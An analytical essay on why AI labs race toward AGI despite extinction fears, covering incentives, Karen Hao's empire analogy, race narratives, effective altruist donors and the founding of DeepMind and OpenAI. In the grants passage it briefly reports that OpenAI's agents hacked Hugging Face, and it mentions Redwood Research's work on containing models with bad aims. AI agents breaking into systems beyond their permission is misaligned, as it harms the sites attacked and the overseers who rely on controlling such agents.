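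Several lab leaders say AI could kill everyone, and they build it anyway. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and considers whether incentives explain this. An engineer may think everyone will probably die but stay because quitting would barely change the odds and would mean giving up a large salary. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explains only part of the behaviour. They suspect that many executives accept the extinction argument in the abstract without really feeling it, and have got used to levels of risk that no bridge engineer would tolerate. In the example's terms, such an executive quotes a high probability of disaster but acts on a low D. Yudkowsky and Soares are guessing at other people's states of mind, though they had spoken to many of these people.

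### AI companies as empires

The journalist Karen Hao gives a more historical account of the pressure to grow in *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI based on interviews with about 260 people. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, she explained its argument by comparing AI companies to empires. The British Empire claimed to be morally better than the Dutch, and the French claimed to be better than the British. Each used its supposedly worse rivals to justify taking other people's land and labour. Hao thinks AI companies behave in the same way, each maintaining that it has to become powerful because otherwise somebody worse will win. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google in their private emails.

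Such a belief makes racing more attractive. In the example, suppose the leader also counts losing to the rival as a loss of 100, equal in size to the gain from winning. Taking care is then better against any rival only if D exceeds about 1,006, more than twice the earlier figure. A leader with strong moral convictions about a competitor may therefore accept more danger than one who only wants the money. Governments can reason this way too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think like that might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

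Hao traces the industry's demand for capital to OpenAI. DeepMind had already said it wanted to build AGI, but she says it did not treat this as a race or as something that needed enormous resources. OpenAI bet on scaling laws, the finding that a model improves predictably with more size, training data and computing power, which meant that a company could buy progress. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of Hao's book, recounts that Altman sometimes phoned Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, every day to beg for more computing power. In January 2025 OpenAI announced a $500 billion infrastructure project with SoftBank and Oracle. Investors on that scale want a return, and a chief executive who slows down for safety has to explain the delay to them.

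Competitors' reactions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, are good evidence for the structural view. Google's management declared an internal "code red" the next month, and Meta turned from virtual worlds to AI products. The two companies had very different leaders and businesses, yet both moved in the same direction.

Part of Hao's argument is about the people this growth harms. Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan worker, earned less than $13 a day reading descriptions of sexual violence so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. When Hao reported on this work, OpenAI told her it was necessary for the company's mission of benefiting humanity. Hao sees this as the way an empire justifies itself, by promising a benefit for everyone to excuse harm to people who have no say. Her concern bears most directly on the concentration of power, one kind of AI risk.

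The comparison is limited because the East India Company, Hao's main example of a business that turned into an imperial power, ruled much of India with its own army, whereas AI companies still depend on governments to let them build and export. Her account is also only partly structural. She credits OpenAI with starting the race and attributes much of the company's success to Altman's talent for telling people what they want to hear. As she tells it, a choice by a few people meant that rivals had to spend heavily or fall behind. Barnett and colleagues would presumably answer that somebody was bound to scale up once the computing power existed.

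Governments also add pressure. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly because they fear attack or coercion by others, so leaders who face more competition abroad are more willing to speed up adoption. Hao thinks the American government and Silicon Valley now use each other to expand, much as the British Crown and the East India Company did.

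But the same rivalry between states can lead to very different policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how two American administrations drew opposite conclusions from the contest with China. Biden's officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. They defined winning as getting the world to use American technology, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. The rivalry explains why both administrations cared so much about AI, but explaining their policies requires knowing what their officials believed.

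### Whether belief in a race helps to cause it

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing as making decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They point out that the case for racing assumes someone else is already racing or soon will be. If that assumption is false, acting on it could lead others to start racing.

Suppose the two-lab example is changed so that one reckless lab is enough to raise the chance of disaster to 20%, and care by the other lab doesn't reduce it at all. A leader whose rival races should then race too, however terrible a disaster would be, because holding back would give up the prize without lowering the risk. If the rival takes care, the leader should too, as long as D is above about 163. So two leaders who are equally afraid of disaster could both take care or both race, depending only on what each expects the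 other to do, and a convincing rumour could start a race. This version is also the closest to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption that one agent's behaviour hardly changes the risk.

Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. His decision gave every other lab another competitor. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some lab employees also say openly that a race to the bottom is inevitable.

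The evidence that China is racing towards AGI is mixed at best. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious national effort would probably require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and China's March 2026 five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, but warned that it might feel compelled to join a race if the American story of one took hold.

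That story is useful to the companies that tell it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI gives the current course of AI a "veneer of inevitability", which keeps investment coming and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. *Myth, Power, and Agency*, an academic forum on military AI, raises a similar concern about self-fulfilling prophecies in defence. In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would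 "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though that doesn't prove the warning persuaded him.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that OpenAI's founders did not talk about China when they began. The founders' emails from 2015 and 2016 were about Google. If their stated reason for building AI has changed while they have kept building it, that reason may not be the real one.

Still, the belief in a race can be both convenient and true. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors, and would do so even if nobody mentioned China. Most of the evidence for a self-fulfilling prophecy comes from speeches, advertisements and policy papers, which show that companies promoted the idea of a race but not that it led anyone to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. The most direct evidence is a remark made at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the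 White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a Chinese participant say that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Leaders who say they are racing only because of their rivals are making a testable claim. They should welcome an agreement to slow down if each side could reliably check that the other was complying. A leader who turned down such an agreement would probably have some other reason to race.

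## The view that shared ideas and donors' money decide

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic drew on many of the same arguments about AI before their companies competed for customers. On the third view, this shared background explains more than any one leader's character or market pressure. A small community came to believe that AGI was possible and might end humanity. A few rich donors paid its members to work on the problem full time, and many later took jobs in labs, universities and government. If this view is right, replacing one lab leader with another from the same circle would change little, but a change in the community's beliefs or donors could affect several labs at once.

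The philosopher Émile P. Torres spent ten years in this community before becoming one of its critics. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains what most companies do, but at most half of what the AI labs do. Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested in labs because they expected to make money, but Torres argues that the founders of DeepMind started theirs because they thought superintelligence would be the most important event in human history.

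Competition and capital can't easily explain why DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI when there was no market for it. Competition explains much better what happened after ChatGPT, when large companies with few ties to the community rushed into the field.

### Effective altruism and extinction risk

Much of the community belongs to effective altruism or developed alongside it. A group of Oxford academics named the movement in 2011. Its members use evidence and arithmetic to try to work out how to do the most good. Their main tool is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be.

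Karen Hao describes an early example in *Gods and Demons*, the chapter of *Empire of AI* about the movement. In 2013 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, compared a graduate who works for a charity with one who gets rich and donates. The donor might pay for two charity workers, each at an organisation ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. MacAskill also assumed that half the good the graduate would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway, so the donor does 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good. Hao rightly calls the inputs arbitrary, but the argument persuaded people to "earn to give", including Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

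Effective altruists look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. This led them to malaria nets, factory farming and the risk of human extinction. A 1% chance of an event that kills all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Longtermists also count people who might live in the distant future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. When that many possible lives count, hardly anything that affects only the present seems to matter.

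Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object that the probabilities in these sums are experts' guesses about something unprecedented. If you multiply a guess by a nearly infinite number, they argue, you can make any living person's rights look negligible. This objection is strong against longtermism but weaker against worrying about extinction at all, since the 80 million people in the simpler sum are already alive. That sum, too, is only as reliable as the source of its 1%.

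Fear of AI is older than effective altruism. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the donors and organisations involved, begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI. Its staff came to think that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and in 2005 they began working on that danger instead. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), helped create the "rationalist" subculture around the blog LessWrong, whose members try to reason more accurately, often using numbers.

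From about 2015, influence shifted to less pessimistic people. Campos and Schiff single out Dario Amodei, the researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy. All three expected AI to improve gradually, which would give researchers time to learn from real systems. The companies building AI had the best systems, so people who feared AI had a reason to work for them.

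### Effective altruists at OpenAI

According to Hao, many of the safety staff at OpenAI were early effective altruists. People on the movement's online forums encouraged readers to take jobs at the big labs, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, and act as watchdogs there. Members brought with them terms such as "timeline", which means how soon a person expects AGI, and "p(doom)", the probability a person gives to catastrophe.

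Hao traces the departure of Amodei and Anthropic's other founders partly to these beliefs. They took the chance of catastrophe much more seriously than Altman and the other executives did. They had also come to distrust Altman because they thought he had not been open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Their beliefs made the distrust worse, because they thought a dishonest executive at an AGI company could endanger everyone.

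The safety staff also helped make OpenAI successful. Hao reports that work on scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) all began as safety projects. OpenAI combined the three into its most compelling products. Many of the safety staff felt Altman had turned their work against its purpose. Other researchers might have made the same discoveries a little later, so it is hard to say how much the safety staff's work sped up AI development.

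In November 2022 FTX collapsed, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Many people in the technology industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists. A rival movement, effective accelerationism, started largely as a joke about effective altruists and grew into a serious push to build AI as fast as possible. People nicknamed the two sides "Doomers" and "Boomers". Hao thinks both were "preaching from the same bible", because both treated AGI as more or less inevitable and wanted people like themselves to control it.

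She may well be right about where the two sides got their ideas, but if she is, those ideas are less useful for explaining decisions. Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of advanced AI, Amodei builds it while warning about it, and the accelerationists want nothing to slow it down. You can infer that someone from this world takes AGI seriously, but you can infer very little about what they will do.

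### How the AI safety field grew

The most detailed academic account of the community is by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, told Hendrix that the team began in 2022 because Bankman-Fried was pouring money into a group that was already close-knit and well placed. On the podcast episode Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said they started with the recipients of his charity, the FTX Future Fund, and with the website of 80,000 Hours. (80,000 Hours, whose interview with Jasmine Sun is the main source for her argument about lab leaders' beliefs, is itself an effective altruist organisation.)

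The team then examined four kinds of activity: forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through web forums and career advice. Their introduction describes an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student decides on a career reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends the evenings reading forum papers on how to make the models safe.

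Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce each other and have produced an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching public debate.

One of Ahmed's examples suggests that money can spread an agenda among people who don't share the beliefs behind it. The Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching and do research. Ahmed told Hendrix that they thought of it as a grant like any other and did not look into the donor's aims. She had also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

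*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls this study an ethnography, though much of what the team observed was online. Starting from one donor's grantees is a good way to find out what the money reached, but it can't show how many researchers would have worried about AI without it. Ahmed is critical of the field, which she thinks ignores obvious remedies such as not using AI for some purposes, but she described most of the members she had interviewed as very earnest.

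The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the AI safety field was more divided than an outsider might infer. A commenter on the forum version, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, objected that the vast majority of the 17 interviewees seemed to work for labs, for Open Philanthropy or for its allies and grantees. If so, the disagreement is more striking, since these are the people one would most expect to agree.

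AI safety researchers do keep to themselves professionally. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, shows that they and researchers who study present harms such as discrimination mostly work within their own groups. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers, by building their own institutions outside academia, may have lost some of its strengths while escaping its problems.

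### The critique of AGI ideologies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres make a broader accusation in a 2024 paper, where they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four generally hope that technology will let people transcend their biology, merge with machines and spread through the universe. Gebru and Torres argue that these hopes and the fear of extinction drive the race to build AGI, and that the same few people and funders appear repeatedly.

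*The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the whole bundle of ideas to eugenics, according to the page about the paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR. Part of the evidence is biographical. The biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. According to Globaia, members of an extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence in the 1990s.

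Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined purpose, but a system meant to do anything has no defined purpose to test against. Their example is Galactica, which Meta advertised as able to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Labs now partly answer the objection by testing general models for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. However, they can only test for dangers they have thought of.

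The historical claim is harder to assess. Torres told Hendrix that people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI today if these ideologies had never existed. The biographies give this some support. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", and Hassabis were both involved in the movement before they co-founded DeepMind. But the researchers who proposed the first AI workshop in 1955 already wanted machines that could do the most advanced kinds of human thinking. That ambition predates most of the seven ideologies, so the community is probably more responsible for reviving the goal of AGI than for inventing it.

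Brennan's reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The label groups bitter opponents together. Huxley's opinions are poor evidence of what an engineer believes today, and Globaia acknowledges that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies.

Still, such critics have a useful answer to determinism. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue in which the paper appeared, told Hendrix that developers could go back to building tools for specific problems, such as diagnosing a disease. These tools are easier to understand and control. Companies could have put more money into them, and if they didn't because their founders were set on AGI, then ideas did affect the level of risk.

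### From grants to safety research

The largest donors to AI safety are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, began working with the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2011, and the partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By 2023 it had made $330 million in grants to reduce extreme risks from AI, by Campos and Schiff's count. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026.

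Very few people decide where this money goes. A typical grant needs the active approval of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff also help create organisations they think should exist. The links from money to new jobs and research programmes are therefore well documented, often by the funder itself, but what those jobs and programmes lead to is mostly inferred.

| Coefficient Giving's grant | What it pays for | What remains to be shown |
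|---|---|---|
| $160 million to Resolution, its largest AI safety grant | A new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) | That the methods work and that labs adopt them |
| More than $70 million over two years, recommended for Redwood Research | More work from a group that pioneered research on limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims | That labs become safer than they would have been with their own research alone |
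| $68 million over three years, recommended for Epoch AI | Roughly triple the capacity to publish data on AI progress | That officials and companies make better decisions because of the data |
| $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute | Drawing top mathematicians into AI safety | That they solve problems others would not have solved |

Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This is the best recent example of a grant leading to something useful, because a company investigating itself has reasons to be lenient. But Greenblatt was one of several people involved, and another investigator might have taken his place.

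Campos and Schiff explain why donors struggle to get further than this. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can learn from repeated cases, and if it never happens, nobody can say which grant prevented it. Donors fall back on indirect signs of success and then disagree about what those signs mean. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the community, shut down a core programme because it wasn't sure whether the programme had done more good than harm. There is a similar argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which critics say sped up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety.

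The community's main defence of its spending is that nobody else would have paid for this research. This is fairly convincing for the early years. When the first safety researchers looked for support, there were no university courses or qualifications in the subject, so donors had to back people without the usual credentials. Hao cites estimates that funding for the field averaged less than $50 million a year in the seven years before 2021 and exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022. The defence is weaker now that labs and governments pay for safety research too. Ahmed points out that effective altruists chose AI safety partly because it was neglected, and that it no longer is.

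Other donors are smaller or less reliable. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, typically gives tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, and it was in the news for weeks. The labs didn't pause, and Musk founded xAI three months after signing. The letter probably made politicians more worried about AI, but it appeared four months after ChatGPT, when many people were becoming worried anyway.

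The FTX Future Fund shows how much a field can depend on one person. In early 2022, Bankman-Fried said the fund would give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion. It dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that November. Ahmed had wondered whether the whole community would disappear within a year. The community kept growing, which suggests that by then its members' beliefs and its other donors could sustain it.

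Much of the next donor money will come from the labs themselves. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders have promised 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, when the company restructured in October 2025. The Foundation pledged $25 billion to medical research and to protecting society from AI's dangers. It is too early to trace any reduction in AI risk to that pledge. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

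This creates a conflict of interest. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depends on those listings, so the researchers who are supposed to criticise the labs may be better funded when the labs do well. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to a *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026), he says that he and Tuna invested to promote safety, and he has worried publicly that AI is advancing too fast for society to control. The Hugging Face investigation is a weak test of Redwood's independence because it concerned Anthropic's main rival.

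The couple's other giving suggests that they don't care only about the far future. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to global health programmes from 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Coefficient has also promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*).

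### From donations to laws

Donors also pay for people to work in government. Jacob Metcalf, the other editor of the journal issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist groups spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Müller and Spielkamp describe how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

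Müller and Spielkamp think this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. It shows access, but not that Katz changed Heinrich's mind or that Schumer chose Heinrich because of Katz. Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Katz arrived.

The link between grants and legislation is clearer in California. Open Philanthropy gave more than $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on extinction that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed. The center's separate lobbying arm then co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. These facts are on the public record, but it's an inference that Open Philanthropy's money helped to produce the bill, because the grant went to the charity and not to its lobbying arm. California passed a weaker law, SB 53, in 2025.

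Money spent directly on elections has a mixed record. Bankman-Fried gave tens of millions of dollars to politicians of both parties. One recipient, the first candidate for Congress with effective altruist backing, lost a 2022 primary in Oregon.

Investors who oppose strict AI rules have since organised on a larger scale. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political committee, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million. Its first public target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

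The committees' donors and targets are public. Their effect on laws is harder to see, because most of it may come from frightening legislators they never campaign against. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a month after the campaign against Bores began, but only after agreeing on changes that weakened it. The signing doesn't fit the view that money alone decides policy, though the committee may still have discouraged lawmakers in other states.

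These fights also make it harder to argue that a single community is in charge. Brockman and Amodei worked together at OpenAI and heard the same arguments about AI risk, but Brockman now funds the opposite side from Amodei's company.

### Whether talk of extinction is marketing

Critics often say that lab leaders warn of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts people from the harm AI already does. Müller and Spielkamp explain why a company might lose little money by giving such warnings. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if AI destroys humanity, profits no longer matter. Rules about discrimination or copyright would cost the company money much sooner. Ahmed mentions Gebru's related complaint that even campaigners who want to stop AI add to the hype by stressing how powerful it is.

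The earliest believers in AI risk had no chatbot to promote, so whether or not their reasoning was sound, they didn't invent the danger as marketing. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that since 2010 he has thought superintelligence would probably kill or severely disempower everyone if anyone built it under anything like current conditions. MIRI's staff came to believe AGI was dangerous in 2005, when their organisation existed to build it faster.

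Altman is a harder case. In February 2015, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product then, but within months he was asking Musk, who was already known for fearing AI, to support the new lab that became OpenAI. As OpenAI grew, he talked about extinction less, and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention it. He dropped the warnings when he had products that they might have helped to sell. He may also have used them to attract donors and idealistic researchers, and stopped when he no longer needed to. His public statements fit either explanation, as well as a sincere change of mind.

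Many of the executives who profit most from AI have never argued that it could cause human extinction. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. If talk of extinction were good advertising for the whole industry, they would have had good reason to use it too. Such talk might still help a young lab that needs to persuade researchers and investors that its work is very important.

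Money doesn't seem to have made the AI industry popular. After a discussion with AI executives, Jasmine Sun concluded that the industry's reputation was too damaged for advertising to help, according to Qureshi's summary of her interview with 80,000 Hours.

Warnings can also lead to regulation of the companies that issue them, so a company's response to proposed laws is some evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. A company that issued warnings only for publicity would probably oppose binding rules, but a sincere company might also oppose a bill it thought was badly written. Anthropic has spent money in support of regulation, which is better evidence of sincerity. In October 2025, David Sacks of the White House instead accused the company of using fear to get rules that would hurt its competitors. But SB-53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties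 on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and mostly spares the startups that Sacks said he wanted to protect.

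## Would the leading labs have existed without their founders and first backers?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a few decisions by a few people, who usually had other options. A founder made little difference if somebody else would have started much the same lab a year later. The best evidence of what would have happened otherwise comes from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Demis Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, and from the emails, messages and testimony in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Musk lost the suit.

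### DeepMind's first money

Hassabis looked for investors in 2010, when AI could not recognise a cat in a photograph. His business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) wrote up, he recalled that people were "quite confused". He and his co-founder Shane Legg looked for investors at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of the biography, Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel.

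Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, bought about half of DeepMind for roughly $2 million, Mallaby told Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026). Most of the enthusiasm came from Luke Nosek, a partner who had pushed the firm to invest in SpaceX and wanted to find the next Elon Musk. Hassabis refused to leave London, which put the other partners off, so Nosek offered to fly there for board meetings.

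Jasmine Sun uses this story as evidence that one person's belief can decide what gets built. She told 80,000 Hours that Thiel thought funding DeepMind was crazy. In Mallaby's less dramatic version, Thiel kept his distance, but he and Nosek both saw Hassabis as a founder who would never quit. The serious arguments inside the firm came later, when DeepMind needed larger sums.

Without Nosek, the most likely backer was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought that building AGI meant "finding God's algorithm", but nobody knows whether he would have put up the money. Mallaby says that Hassabis would have been happy to do the work at a university, but that it wasn't possible there.

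He could also have waited. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students showed that neural networks could recognise images far better than older methods, and then auctioned a company whose only assets were themselves. DeepMind bid $10 million and Google won with $44 million, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of the lab. So within about two years of Nosek's investment, a few good researchers with no product could raise far more than Nosek had invested. He may have brought DeepMind forward by about two years, which mattered because by 2012 a new London startup would have been competing with Google for the same few people.

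### Why DeepMind sold to Google

DeepMind's later investors were easier to replace. Musk put in $5 million, according to Huxiu. Jaan Tallinn said in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company. Nosek kept promising that Founders Fund would lead the third round in 2013, but his partners wanted to know what the product was and decided at the last minute not to lead it. DeepMind still raised $25 million, more than half of it from Solina Chau, who was investing for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

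Hassabis was tired of raising money, and by early 2014 he had three possible buyers for DeepMind. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, recounts that Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to realize that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, who also made a bid, may have helped cause the sale by bragging about DeepMind to Google's Larry Page. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

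Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, and Mallaby estimates that it then spent almost $10 billion on the lab's research over ten years. The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money without being acquired, so staying independent was possible, though hard. But Hassabis couldn't have known that in 2014, and investors may have funded those later labs partly because of what DeepMind had achieved with Google's money.

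### How to divide the credit

If a lab needs one founder and one funder, and neither has a substitute, the lab wouldn't exist without both. The founder and the funder therefore each have a counterfactual impact of 100% of the lab. These impacts add up to 200%, so they can't be shares of the credit.

Suppose two funders were each willing to pay for the lab. If one dropped out, the other would step in, so each funder's counterfactual impact is zero, even though the lab could not exist without at least one of them.

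Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide credit so that the shares add up to 100%. Here, that means imagining the founder and the two funders arriving one at a time, in random order. The lab becomes possible once the founder and at least one funder have arrived, and whoever's arrival makes it possible gets all the credit for that order.

| Order of arrival | Who makes the lab possible |
|---|---|
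| Founder, funder A, funder B | Funder A |
| Founder, funder B, funder A | Funder B |
| Funder A, founder, funder B | Founder |
| Funder A, funder B, founder | Founder |
| Funder B, founder, funder A | Founder |
| Funder B, funder A, founder | Founder |

The founder gets an average of 2/3 over the six orders, and each funder gets 1/6. With n interchangeable funders, the founder gets n/(n + 1) and each funder gets 1/(n(n + 1)).

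DeepMind in 2010 falls between the two cases. If there was a 50% chance that Gammon would have invested, Nosek's expected counterfactual impact was 50%. Nosek's Shapley share would be 1/2 if Gammon would not have invested and 1/6 if he would have, which averages 1/3. By 2014, if all three bidders could have kept DeepMind going, the founders' share was 3/4 and each bidder's was 1/12. That share is probably too high for Musk, who might not have been able to raise the money.

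Counterfactual impact is the right measure for a funder deciding whether to back a lab, because it estimates what the money will change. But if two funders each reason that the other would pay anyway, both can fund a dangerous lab and truthfully say they made no difference. The Shapley value assigns each of them a share of the blame. Researchers who say someone else would take their job if they quit are in the same position.

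Both calculations account only for whether the lab exists. Without a particular founder or funder, a lab would often still have been founded, but later or with different people in charge, and those differences may matter more for AI risk than who gets the credit.

### OpenAI's founding in 2015

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk to suggest that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman ran, begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, but the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

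Musk was easy to persuade. According to passages from Mallaby's book in *Book review*, he was still bitter about losing DeepMind to Google. He and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, heard the lab's plans, and then backed a competitor. Hassabis felt double-crossed, because he had hoped to reduce the danger by gathering the best researchers in a single team. If Musk had succeeded in buying DeepMind, he would have had much less reason to pay for a rival, and Altman would have had to find another backer.

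The researchers were harder to get than the money. In *OpenAI Email Archives*, Greg Brockman's list of competitors' offers in early 2016 includes a verbal offer from Facebook to Wojciech Zaremba of about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's founding staff had joined for $175,000 a year and a small stake in Y Combinator's startups. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make them all large counteroffers, and the next day they got a $100,000 raise. On those figures, Zaremba gave up nearly a million dollars a year, before counting the stock.

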